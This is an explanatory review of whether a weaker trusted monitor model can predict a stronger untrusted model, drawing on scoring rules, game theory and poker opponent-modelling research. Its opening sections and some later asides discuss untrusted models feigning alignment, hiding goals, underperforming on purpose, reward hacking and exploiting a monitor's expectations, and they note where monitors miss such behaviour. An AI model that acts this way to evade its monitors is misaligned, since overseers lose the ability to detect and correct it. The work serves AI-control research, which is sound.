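# How well a trusted monitor model can predict an untrusted model's choices

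## What it means to predict another agent, and how predictions are scored

AI developers use some models to check the work of others. In one arrangement that is important to AI safety, a weaker model checks a stronger one, and the developer has good reason to think only the weaker model is harmless. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a research agenda from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), lists the monitoring of smarter, untrusted systems by humans and weaker, relatively trusted systems among the frontiers of research on controlling AI. Usually the weaker model reads an action that the stronger one proposes and rates how suspicious it looks. A harder task is to predict what the stronger model will do. In that task, the monitor is the weaker model acting as a predictor, and the target is the stronger model.

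A model is trusted if its developers are confident that it is not working against them, and untrusted otherwise. The label depends on the developers' evidence, so a well-behaved model can still be untrusted.

Buck Shlegeris, a researcher on AI control, explained in *untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* why the models developers can trust tend to be the weaker ones. Developers cannot reliably test whether a model is only pretending to share their aims, but they can test whether it has the strategic reasoning and situational awareness it would need to pretend. They can trust the models that lack these abilities, which are also the less capable models. Shlegeris expected this link between trust and weakness to disappear if someone found a better test. Singapore AISI still describes the alignment of the overseeing AI as unverified and calls this a core research gap.

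Anyone who wants to rely on such a monitor needs to know how accurate its predictions can be, and whether a target that has worked out what the monitor expects could exploit those expectations. They also need to know how to interpret a prediction gap, meaning a difference between what the monitor predicted and what the target did. A gap might be a sign of a hidden goal, deliberate underperformance, or only a poor monitor. Evidence on these questions comes from poker, chess and simple guessing games, as well as from experiments with language models.

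### Actions, strategies and goals

Computer scientists had studied this kind of prediction for decades before language models, mostly under the name of opponent modelling. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) define a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the history so far and returns a prediction about some property of the agent. That property can be the agent's next action, its goal, or its strategy, which is the rule that gives the probability of each action a after history H, written P(a|H).

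A monitor can predict one of these well and another poorly. Suppose a target chooses between two actions, A and B, and prefers A. A monitor that always guesses A will be right more often than not, whether the target picks A 55% of the time or 95% of the time. It predicts the actions about as well as possible, but its guesses give almost no information about the target's strategy. If B is the harmful action, the developer most wants to know whether the target picks it 5% or 45% of the time.

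A model can improve at playing against an opponent and still forecast that opponent's choices poorly. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play repeated hide-and-seek with two hiding places against algorithms whose true probabilities the researchers knew in every round. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on records of earlier games, and its winnings against the algorithm it had trained on rose in both roles. But on six recorded games, one trained version's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.131 against the true probabilities, compared with 0.052 for a constant forecast. Good play and poor forecasts can occur together because, in a game with two actions, every forecast on the same side of 0.5 leads to the same choice, so a player can choose well using inaccurate probabilities. This reasoning doesn't depend on the results from the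 six games, which are a small sample.

A good estimate of the target's strategy can likewise leave its goal uncertain. The monitor sees the target in only some situations, and two targets with different goals may behave identically in all of them. An honest employee and a thief who knows that the cameras are on have the same record. Their strategies differ only in situations that have not come up yet, and the record is little help in predicting what each will do there without some idea of their goals. Albrecht and Stone also note that many methods assume the target's behaviour is fixed. If the target learns, perhaps by building its own model of the monitor, an accurate estimate can become outdated.

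### Scoring a forecast

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of guesses that are right. Suppose the target chooses between A and B at random, picking A 70% of the time, with each choice independent of the last. A monitor that always guesses A has an accuracy of 70%. One that imitates the target, guessing A in a random 70% of rounds and B in the rest, is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

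Accuracy doesn't measure how sure the monitor was. Measuring that requires the monitor to state a probability, which is usually scored with the Brier score or the log loss. Cosma Shalizi's teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) defines both for a yes-or-no event. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better on both measures.

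With a forecast of 0.7 for A, the Brier score is 0.3² = 0.09 when the target picks A and 0.7² = 0.49 when it picks B. For a target that picks A 70% of the time, the average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The log loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.357 when the target picks A and −ln 0.3 = 1.204 when it picks B, and the weighted average is 0.611. The table gives the long-run averages for other forecasts about the same target.

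| Forecast for A | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.765 |
| 1.0 | 70% | 0.30 | infinite |

Three of these forecasts have the same accuracy, but only one gives the correct probability for the target's choice. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 0.9 does no better than a forecast of 0.5, which expresses no knowledge of what the target will choose. Log loss penalizes overconfidence even more heavily, and it becomes infinite if the target chooses B even once after the monitor predicts A with certainty.

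The true probability gets the best score in both columns because both scores are strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a score as strictly proper if a forecaster does best on average only by stating exactly what it believes. Accuracy is proper in a weaker sense, since no forecast does better than an honest one but many dishonest ones do equally well. Some natural-looking scores are not proper at all. Under the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better, an honest forecast of 0.7 averages 0.42 and a false claim of certainty averages 0.30, so training a monitor on that score would teach it to exaggerate. Published Brier scores may also use a different scale. Gneiting and Raftery add up the squared errors over all possible outcomes, which doubles every figure when there are two outcomes,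 so 0.21 and 0.25 become 0.42 and 0.50.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. In Shalizi's example, a forecaster who announces a 90% chance of snow on certain days is calibrated if it snows on 90% of them. Calibration is useful in a monitor because a developer can then take its probabilities at face value, but it is a fairly weak property. Suppose a target picks A seven times, then B three times, and keeps repeating this cycle. A monitor that gives A a probability of 0.7 in every round is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.21, compared with zero for a monitor that uses the cycle to predict each choice with certainty.

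### Baselines and ceilings

Interpreting an accuracy score requires a baseline and a predictability ceiling. The baseline is the score of a simple predictor, such as one that always guesses the target's most common choice. The predictability ceiling is the best accuracy anyone could reach given the randomness in the target's choices. The cycling target and the random target both pick A 70% of the time, so this baseline is 70% for both. The ceiling for the random target is also 70%, so no monitor can be expected to beat the baseline. The ceiling for the cycling target is 100%, so a monitor that scores 70% could still improve.

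Meteorologists combine such reference points in a skill score, which divides the forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement that an ideal forecast would make. (Normalized simulatability gain, a measure from research on explanations, has the same form.) The score depends on which forecast counts as ideal. Gneiting and Raftery note that it is usually one that gives the actual outcome a probability of 1. In that case, a forecast of 0.7 for the random target, with 0.5 as the reference, has a skill of only (0.25 − 0.21) / 0.25 = 0.16. If the ideal is instead the best forecast that anyone could achieve, the same forecast has a skill of 1. Gneiting and Raftery also warn against comparing scores from different sets of situations, because some situations are easier to predict. Their warning is especially relevant to any comparison between poker, chess and language models.

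Economists use the achievable standard and call the result completeness. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) applies it to the sure amounts of money that people consider equal in value to a lottery, to people's first moves in unfamiliar games and to people's attempts to produce random sequences. With enough observations of each situation, a table of what people typically did there is the best predictor available, and its accuracy sets the ceiling. A table built from few observations can be quite poor. An earlier paper, *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017), found that existing behavioural theories captured roughly 15% of the predictable variation in human-made random sequences, measured against a machine learning algorithm.

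The highest accuracy a predictor can reach depends on what it can observe. Astronomers can easily predict the movements of planets from what they measure, but investors struggle to predict share prices from the information they have. If the target bases its choice on a fact the monitor cannot see, the monitor will face what looks like randomness, even if the target never randomises.

We can measure a language model's randomness directly by running it again on the same input. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) defines its forecasting target as a statistic of the model's answer distribution, such as the probability that a fresh run will produce the same answer, and estimates it from ten runs. Ten runs are practical but give a rough estimate. If the true rate is 70%, an estimate from ten independent runs has a standard error of about 14 percentage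 points, so even a perfect forecast would appear to be wrong.

Baselines need as much thought as ceilings, and always guessing the most common choice is often too weak. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared fifteen ways of predicting how often a language model behaves in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user pushes back. On nine behavioural evaluations, it measured how well the predicted rates correlated with the real ones across conditions. When models predicted their own behaviour from a description of the situation, the average correlation was 0.04. Predicting from the average behaviour of the other models, which requires no contact with the target model, reached 0.53.

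The average predicted some behaviours far better than others. Its correlation was 0.89 for reward hacking, where a model exploits loopholes in how a task is graded, and −0.09 on one test of whether agents comply with policy. Blandfort and Pawar treat it mainly as a way to separate what models share from what is peculiar to each. This matters for a monitor because a decent score may reflect only familiarity with AI models in general. If only one model has a hidden goal, the average of the others will not reveal it.

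### Best responses and equilibrium

A target that knows about the monitor may react to being predicted, whereas the weather does not react to a forecast. Game theory has terms for describing this, and rock-paper-scissors is enough to introduce them. A win scores one point, a loss minus one, and a draw zero.

Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this player, paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points. Rock breaks even, and scissors loses 0.25 points on average. Always playing paper is therefore the best response, the strategy that scores highest against that opponent. If both players instead choose each action a third of the time, neither can gain by changing only its own strategy, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. A player who chooses each action a third of the time scores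 zero on average whatever the opponent does.

Exploitability is how much a strategy can lose, relative to equilibrium play, to an opponent that knows it. The player who leans towards rock has an exploitability of 0.25. The player who always answers with paper has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who knows this will play scissors every time. So a player who acts on a correct prediction to win a quarter of a point per round risks losing a whole point, and will lose it if the lean towards rock was bait. Researchers have measured the same trade-off in poker. A monitor that concentrates its scrutiny where it expects trouble takes the same kind of risk as the player who always plays paper.

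At this equilibrium, an opponent can know the agent's whole strategy, which is to play each action with probability one third, and still guess its next action correctly only one time in three.

### Predicting the result without the moves

A weak monitor can sometimes predict the outcome of a strong target's choices even when it can't predict the choices themselves. In chess, predicting a strong player's individual moves may require being about as strong, but predicting who will win does not. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player asked to predict either man's next move can only look for the best move they can find, and will give the same answer for both, but can still predict with some confidence that Kasparov will win. Yudkowsky also describes a visitor whose friend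 is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but is sure the car will end up at the airport.

One reader objected that a pinball also ends up in the hole at the bottom of the machine by a path nobody can calculate, though gravity isn't intelligent. Another replied that the odds of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will finish, but simulating a chess game from a weak player's odds for each of Kasparov's moves would produce a mediocre game with no clear winner. The prediction that Kasparov wins comes from knowing what he is trying to do and that he is good at it.

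Greater strength can thus make a target's results easier to predict while its moves remain hard to predict. Some evidence suggests that capable language models' individual decisions are predictable too. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's underlying beliefs from some of its responses, such as its answers to questions about probabilities, and uses them to predict responses held back from the analysis, such as its decisions. For highly capable models, the predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variation in three domains. The predictor had already seen other examples of the same kind of action, which made the task easier than forecasting something new. When being predictable is a disadvantage, as in rock-paper-scissors, a strong player will randomise, so no one can predict its moves or who will win a round.

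The chess and airport predictions both rely on a known goal. The rules of chess define Kasparov's goal, and the visitor assumes the friend wants to get them to the airport on time. An untrusted model's goal is uncertain. A driver who wanted the visitor to miss the flight could take a wrong turn at any junction, and a visitor who didn't know the city couldn't tell it from the other turns.

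## Poker: learning how an opponent plays when its cards stay hidden

A poker player knows that the opponent wants to win chips but can't see the opponent's cards. A bet can come from a strong hand or from a bluff with a weak one, so to predict the opponent, the player has to learn how often the opponent bets with each kind of hand.

In Texas hold'em, the best-known version of poker, each player gets two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards over several rounds of betting. In each round, a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the other player's bet) or raise. If nobody folds, the hand ends in a showdown, where both players reveal their cards. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2005) explains why opponents in this game are so hard to model. The two-player game with fixed bet sizes has about 10¹⁸ states, so a player will almost never meet exactly the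 same situation twice. Matches against people last a few hundred hands at most, as *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005) also points out. Over so few hands, luck has a large effect on winnings, so they are weak evidence of whether a model of the opponent is right.

Folding adds another problem because it ends the hand with the cards face down. The observer knows what the opponent did but not which cards it held, and needs both to estimate the opponent's strategy.

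### Counting, and what a fold does to it

If every card were visible, an opponent's fixed strategy could be learned by counting its actions in each situation. Southey and colleagues start with a Dirichlet prior, which works like a set of imaginary observations. In their smaller test game, the prior gives folding, calling and raising two imaginary observations each in every situation. Suppose an opponent with a certain card then calls once and raises three times in the same situation. The totals become 2, 3 and 5, so the estimated probabilities are 20%, 30% and 50%. The raw frequencies would be 0%, 25% and 75%, but four hands are weak evidence that the opponent never folds there. The imaginary observations matter less as real ones accumulate.

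After a fold, the observer doesn't know which situation's count to increase. Southey and colleagues handle this with Bayes' rule, applied to whole strategies. If the opponent showed its cards, the probability of the hand under a candidate strategy is proportional to the product of the probabilities that the strategy gives to each of the opponent's actions with those cards. If the cards stayed hidden, the program works out the same product for every holding the opponent could have had, and adds the results. The updated probability of a strategy β is then

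P(β | hands) ∝ P(β) × ∏ P(shown hand | β) × ∏ P(hidden hand | β).

The method assumes a fair deck and an opponent whose strategy never changes. Southey and colleagues call the second assumption unrealistic. The exact calculation was too slow except in small games with few observations, so before each match they drew 1,000 complete strategies from the prior, then adjusted the weight of each as they observed more hands. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) later presented an exact method for a small game, and it outperformed the versions that used sampling.

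The result is a spread of belief over many strategies, and the player still has to choose how to play. Southey and colleagues tried three responses:

- Bayesian best response maximises average winnings over all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities.
- Max a posteriori (MAP) response plays the best response to the single most probable candidate.
- Thompson's response draws one candidate at random, according to the probabilities, and plays the best response to that.

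Suppose the program assigns a 40% probability to a strategy that never bluffs and 30% to each of two strategies that bluff often. MAP folds a mediocre hand to every bet. Thompson's response folds it 40% of the time and otherwise calls, gaining information about how the opponent plays. Bayesian best response calls if bluffs are common enough, on average across the three strategies, to make calling profitable, as they may well be here.

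The smaller test game was Leduc hold'em, which the same group had invented for research. It uses a six-card deck, with one private card for each player, one shared card and two rounds of betting. Each match lasted 200 hands, and the group ran 1,000 matches per pairing in Leduc and 280 in Texas hold'em. Against Leduc opponents drawn from the prior, all three Bayesian players did clearly better than Vexbot, then a leading program, which relied on observed frequencies. MAP and Thompson's response reached a steady winning rate within about ten hands.

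Vexbot also did slightly worse against an equilibrium strategy because it could come to predict that its opponent always had a winning hand. It would then fold so often that it never got the evidence against this prediction. The same problem applies to other predictors.

In Texas hold'em, separate counts for each situation are useless because situations don't recur. An expert described whole strategies with ten numbers, such as how strong a hand must be before the player raises and how often the player bluffs compared with equilibrium play. Thompson's response was the only method tested in this game. It did about as well as Vexbot, with a small lead late in the match.

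These results are close to a best case. The opponents came from the same prior that the Bayesian players used, and Southey and colleagues measured winnings, which can rise even when forecasts are poor. The program's estimates also appeared overconfident against the equilibrium strategy, where one of 1,000 candidate strategies held most of the posterior weight after fewer than 20 hands. Leduc has 468 situations per player, so 20 hands are too few to determine a strategy in any detail. The weight concentrated that quickly because the program had so few candidates.

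### Starting from equilibrium

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, avoid the need for an expert's prior by assuming that the opponent plays an approximate equilibrium strategy until they have evidence otherwise. Their program, Deviation-Based Best Response (DBBR), plays an equilibrium strategy itself for the first 1,000 hands and counts the opponent's actions after each sequence of public events. It then estimates how often the opponent takes each action by combining these counts with the equilibrium frequencies, which it weights as if they came from five extra hands. Suppose the equilibrium strategy raises 50% of the time after a given sequence. If the opponent has reached that point once and didn't raise, the estimate falls to 2.5/6, or 42%. If it has raised 30 times in 100, the estimate is 32.5/105, or 31%.

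These counts don't show which cards the opponent raises with, and DBBR doesn't use the cards shown at the end of a hand. Instead, it assumes that an opponent who raises less often than the equilibrium strategy leaves out the weakest hands first. If the equilibrium strategy raises with the best 50% of hands and the opponent raises only 30% of the time, DBBR models the opponent as raising with its best 30%. It plays a best response to this model and updates it every 50 hands.

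Ganzfried and Sandholm tested DBBR in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Each match had 3,000 hands. To reduce the effect of luck, the players then replayed the same hands with their positions switched. The table gives average winnings per hand in small bets, the size of a raise in the first two rounds.

| Opponent | Equilibrium program | DBBR |
|---|---|---|
| Plays at random | 0.854 | 1.769 |
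| Always folds | 0.646 | 0.719 |
| Always calls | 0.582 | 0.930 |
| Always raises | 0.791 | 1.391 |
| GUS2 | 0.636 | 0.807 |
| Dr. Sahbak | 0.665 | 1.156 |
| Tommybot | 0.552 | 1.054 |

DBBR won more than the equilibrium program against every opponent, even though the two played the same way for the first third of each match. The last three opponents had entered computer poker competitions in 2008 and 2009. Ganzfried and Sandholm chose them because they had done worst, and weak opponents offer the most to exploit.

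Against GUS2 and the program that always raises, DBBR's win rate fell for several hundred hands after it started using its model. In hand 1,006 against the program that always raises, DBBR held nothing better than a ten and raised in the last round, expecting the opponent to fold its many weak hands. The opponent raised again. In a thousand hands of observation, DBBR had rarely seen this opponent respond to a late raise, because the equilibrium strategy DBBR had been playing rarely made one. It therefore assumed the opponent would respond as an equilibrium player would. A monitor that has watched a target only in routine work similarly lacks a record of how the target acts in other situations.

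### Two opponents that look the same

Kuhn poker is small enough to show how much can depend on a guess about hidden cards. The deck has a king, a queen and a jack. Each of the two players puts one chip in the pot (the ante) and gets one card. The first player can bet one chip or check, which means passing without a bet. After a check, the second player has the same choice. A player who faces a bet can call or fold. If neither player folds, the higher card wins.

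Suppose the first player holds the queen, checks, and folds whenever the opponent bets. The opponent has the king in half of these hands and the jack in the other half. Opponent A bets every king and 20% of its jacks, so it bets (100% + 20%)/2 = 60% of the time. Opponent B bets 60% of its kings and 60% of its jacks, so it also bets 60% of the time. The player sees bets equally often from both and never sees the opponent's card after folding. The folded hands are therefore equally likely under A and B, so by Bayes' rule they don't change the prior odds between the two, however many there are.

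Yet the best play is to fold when A bets and call when B bets. A's bets are bluffs with a jack 0.2/1.2 = 17% of the time, while B's are bluffs 50% of the time. A call risks one chip to win the three already in the pot, so it beats folding if the chance p of a bluff satisfies 3p > 1 − p, or p > 25%. On average, each call does a third of a chip worse than folding against A and one chip better against B.

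In equilibrium, the second player bets every king and a third of its jacks (Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot, 2014, *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*). Bluffs are then exactly 25% of bets, so the player with the queen does equally well by calling or folding. An equilibrium opponent would bet in 67% of the queen hands. If DBBR's rule were applied to those hands alone, where the observed rate is 60%, it would remove the weakest bets first and cut the jacks from 33% to 20%, which gives opponent A. The guess is sensible, because a second player never gains by checking a king. But if the opponent is really B, the player will keep folding and give up a chip each time.

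The player can tell the two opponents apart from the hands in which they check, because those hands go straight to a showdown. In 100 hands where the player holds the queen, either opponent checks about 40 times. A always has the jack when it checks, while B has the king about half the time. A single king after a check therefore rules out A, and ten jacks in a row make B about a thousand times less likely relative to A. Since the deck deals kings and jacks equally often, the player can also work out how often the opponent bet each card by subtracting the cards it showed after checking. The player learns more by calling with the king, since A bets 20% of its jacks and B bets 60%. The player can also sometimes call with the queen, which costs a third of a chip on average if the opponent is A.

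Counting only the hands with visible cards would give the wrong betting frequencies. A player who always folds the queen to a bet sees the opponent's card only after a check, so these hands would suggest that neither opponent ever bets. Guo (2026) proves in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* that when the chance of seeing the cards depends on the opponent's action, frequencies from shown hands converge to the wrong values, and more data only increases confidence in them.

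Guo calls opponents like A and B public twins. They are harder to tell apart in larger games, where a later fold can hide the cards even if the opponent didn't bet. Guo's program deliberately plays some hands through to a showdown, within a limit on how much it could lose by doing so in the worst case. In one test with a public twin, the program could guarantee itself only −0.065 chips per hand from betting records alone, however many hands it played. With revealed cards, the guarantee rose to 0.684 after 100,000 hands and 0.794 after ten million, close to the maximum of 0.815. In a separate test with a million hands per run, the program detected the twin in all 30 runs and raised no false alarm in 30 runs with an ordinary opponent.

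### Models that never reach the truth

If an opponent's strategy is fixed, a model of that opponent should eventually match it, given unlimited hands. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, calls this property consistency and proves that sampled Bayesian methods lack it. They fail even in rock-paper-scissors, so hidden cards are not the cause.

Suppose a program models its opponent as a weighted average of three candidate strategies, which play rock 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If the opponent actually plays rock 80% of the time, the program's estimate can still never exceed 50%.

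The method can fail even when some mixture of the candidates is exactly right. In Ganzfried's second example, the opponent plays each action a third of the time, and the candidates' probabilities for rock, paper and scissors are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). An equal mixture of the three would match the opponent perfectly, but Bayes' rule assumes that only one candidate is correct. One rock, one paper and one scissors multiply the candidates' weights by 0.032, 0.018 and 0.030 respectively. If the opponent's choices stay balanced, the first candidate has 99.8% of the weight after 300 rounds. The program then calculates that scissors will earn about 0.2 points per round, when every action earns zero on average.

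Ganzfried's fix is to search all possible strategies, rather than a sample, for the one that is most probable given the prior and the observations. It represents a strategy by the probabilities of whole sequences of the opponent's actions, so the probability of a hand with hidden cards is a weighted sum of those probabilities. Under suitable priors, any local maximum of the function to maximise is also its overall maximum, so a standard algorithm that improves its answer step by step can find the most probable strategy.

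He compared the methods in Kuhn poker against 100 opponents drawn from the prior, playing 3,000 hands with each. By the end, the new method was earning 0.573 chips per hand, compared with 0.576 for a best response to the opponent's true strategy. Bayesian best response earned 0.557, Thompson's response 0.547 and MAP 0.537, while the best equilibrium strategy earned only 0.173. The sampled methods earned nearly as much as the best response to the true strategy with only ten candidates each, compared with 1,000 in *Bayes' Bluff*. Their models did not reliably approach the opponent's true strategy, but they were usually good enough to pick a profitable action.

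The guarantee requires the opponent to keep to one strategy, which excludes opponents that adapt to being modelled. The learner must also keep using a set of strategies whose results together identify the opponent's strategy, playing each in a lasting share of the hands. Ganzfried notes that visiting every situation isn't enough, and that playing the best response to the current model may not collect the necessary information. Vexbot's habit of folding is an example of the second problem. Even with a consistent model, a player with limited data may want a response that allows for errors in that model.

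Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026), in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, relax the condition that the observations must single out one strategy, provided the learner explores enough. If two opponents would look the same however the learner played, the learner would also win the same amount against both, because it sees its own winnings. Opponents A and B are not such a pair, because the learner could tell them apart by calling with the queen.

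Their tests also indicate roughly how many hands such learning takes. They measured the winnings lost by responding to an imperfect model, on a scale where 0 is a perfect response and 1 is the result of assuming random play. In Leduc, Ganzfried's method reached 0.040 after 46,800 hands against opponents with no recognisable style. A faster version by Nguyen and colleagues reached 0.058. When the opponent played a mixture of strategies from a known library of 48, a method that estimated the mixture got below 0.01 with 468 hands, but it did no better than assuming random play against opponents outside the library. The average of other models in Blandfort and Pawar's comparison has the same weakness.

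Exploration also led to larger losses. In matches of 4,680 hands against opponents outside the library, the faster version lost an average of 0.49 on this scale. When it played at random in 10% of its decisions, which satisfies the condition for the guarantee, it lost 1.4, so the extra information didn't make up for the losses from random play over a match of that length.

### Neural networks and language models

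Newer programs can learn to use the record without an explicit model of the opponent. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) write in *AlphaExploitem* that leading poker programs treat each hand as a separate encounter. They trained a neural network to read complete records of earlier hands against the same opponent. In Leduc, it won about 1.0 big blinds per hand (a big blind is a standard unit of betting) from a set of weak opponents, while a version of an earlier program that ignored past hands won about 0.5. It also kept its advantage against weak opponents it had not met in training. However, the network outputs only its own actions, not forecasts of the opponent's.

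In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet play poker in sessions of 100 hands and let some of them keep notes between hands. The note-keepers soon wrote confident descriptions of the other players, including what those players believed about the note-keeper. Lin and Hou checked 56 of the descriptions against actual play and found the direction was right in 55.4% of cases, which is not significantly better than chance. Players whose behaviour was further from the table's average did tend to get stronger descriptions (r = 0.36). All the players ran on the same model, so there may have been few real differences to describe.

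Notes from earlier sessions don't reliably help either. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) had seven frontier models play Texas hold'em at one table and tested the effect of carrying notes from one session to the next. With notes, GPT-5.4's result was about 115 chips per session higher and Kimi K2's about 109 lower, from starting stacks of 1,000, but neither difference was statistically significant with ten pairs of sessions per comparison.

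## Poker: what it costs to act on a wrong model of an opponent

A best response to a model of an opponent wins as much as possible against that model, but the real opponent may play differently. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) measured how much this difference reduces winnings in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The researchers watched seven poker programs play a simple opponent that called and raised with equal probability, typically for five million hands. They counted how often each program took each action, then computed a best response to those frequencies. The full game is too large for that calculation, so they used a simplified version that treats similar hands as identical.

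Each best response then played all seven programs, plus an eighth that approximates equilibrium play. The results are in millibets (thousandths of a small bet) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets per hand.

Every best response beat its intended opponent, and the one aimed at a weak program called A60 won 2,170 per hand. But in the 49 pairings with other opponents, the best responses lost 42 times. The six aimed at other programs all lost to A60, by between 48 and 557, even though A60 can lose almost three times as much as a player who always folds. The equilibrium program won only 93 from A60 but lost to none of the seven.

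Even a small error in the model of the opponent reduced the winnings. S1239 and S1399 are nearly the same program and differ only in how long their equilibrium calculation ran. Against S1239, the best response to S1239 won 106, while the best response to S1399 won 75.

Luck can hide such losses for a long time. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) gives the standard deviation of a single hand as about 6,000 millibets. The best response to one program lost 231 millibets per hand when it played against another. A player losing at that rate needs about 2,600 hands to be 95% confident that it is losing.

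### Hedging against a wrong model

Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise called the restricted Nash response, which is the solution to a modified game. Before each hand, a weighted coin toss decides whether the opponent must follow the model (with probability p) or can play however it likes. The player never learns the result. An opponent that is free to do so will exploit any weakness in the player's strategy, so the player exploits the model only where the gain is worth that risk. With p = 0 the solution is an equilibrium strategy, and with p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

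McCracken and Bowling's *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* had already defined an ε-safe strategy as one that does at most ε worse than a safe value, such as the equilibrium result. The ideal compromise is the ε-safe strategy that wins most against the model, but their method for finding it was too slow for games larger than rock-paper-scissors. Johanson and colleagues proved that every restricted Nash response is this ideal compromise for some value of ε.

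Rock-paper-scissors shows why this works better than simply mixing two strategies. Suppose the model is again a player who chooses rock half the time, paper a quarter of the time and scissors a quarter of the time.

| Strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Wins against the model | Can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| Best response | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
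| Best response 20% of the time, otherwise equilibrium | 0.267 | 0.467 | 0.267 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Best strategy that risks 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Best strategy that risks 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |

The 20% mixture plays more paper and less of both rock and scissors. Playing less rock is a mistake, because rock breaks even against the model and protects the player if the opponent switches to scissors. The best strategy with the same risk takes all the extra paper from scissors, which loses to the model, and wins twice as much as the mixture. The strategy in the last row wins two-thirds as much as the best response with one-third of the risk. Beyond that point, the player has no scissors left to cut and has to play less rock, so each further gain takes more risk than the last.

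The restricted Nash response in this game changes in jumps as p increases. If p is below 2/3, the opponent can use its free rounds to bring its overall play back to one-third of each action, so the player has nothing to exploit and plays the equilibrium strategy. Between 2/3 and 8/9, the modeled play contains more rock than the free rounds can offset, and the solution is the strategy in the last row of the table. Above 8/9, the player plays paper every time.

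Johanson and colleagues chose p for each opponent so that the response could lose at most about 100 millibets per hand in the simplified game, whereas a full best response could lose several thousand.

| Intended opponent | Best response: against it | Best response: average against all eight | Restricted: against it | Restricted: average against all eight | Equilibrium program: against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
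| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 | 123 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 | 70 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 | 68 |
| S2298 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 | 17 |

The restricted responses gave up most of the best responses' winnings against the two weakest programs, A60 and A80, but much less against the others. Against opponents they weren't designed for, they lost in 12 of 49 pairings, by at most 45 millibets per hand, while the best responses lost by as much as 701.

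Restricted responses also worked better than best responses as a library. Johanson and colleagues gave a learning algorithm four responses to choose from during matches of 1,000 hands. With restricted responses, the algorithm won more than the equilibrium program did against two programs that nobody had modelled, but with best responses it did poorly against both.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, found a similar trade-off in Leduc hold'em. When the player had a perfect model of an opponent that calls too often, a restricted response at p = 0.5 kept 46% of the best response's winnings with 6% of its exploitability. With models learned during play, a player that used the best response half the time and equilibrium the rest could lose up to 2.04 chips per hand, while a restricted response with the same model and p could lose up to 0.15.

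### Trusting the model where there is evidence for it

The restricted Nash response uses one value of p for the whole game, although a model learned from observation is more accurate in some situations than in others. Johanson and Bowling studied the effect using an overly aggressive program similar to one called Orange. In the simplified game, an opponent could win at most 28 millibets per hand from the program. They built a model of it from a million hands with all the cards visible. As they raised p, the responses won more against the model but eventually did markedly worse against the program itself, because they were exploiting errors in the model.

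With fewer than 100,000 hands, raising p made the responses both easier to exploit and less profitable. The worst response lost roughly 100 per hand to an opponent that equilibrium play would not have lost to. A million hands of the program playing against itself were also not useful, because the program never entered large parts of the game. For those parts, the model defaulted to assuming that the program would call.

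Johanson and Bowling's data biased response sets p, the probability that the opponent must follow the model, separately for each situation, based on how often the opponent has faced it. In one version, p rises in equal steps from zero to its maximum over the first ten observations. If the maximum is 1 and the opponent has faced a situation four times, p is 0.4. In a situation the opponent has never faced, it is free to do anything, so the player prepares for the worst. With anywhere from 100 to a million hands of data, these responses won about 2 to 20 per hand and could lose no more than about 250. They also remained useful when the data came from the program playing itself. A version that set p to its maximum after a single observation still exploited errors in the model, so the default guess had not been the only problem.

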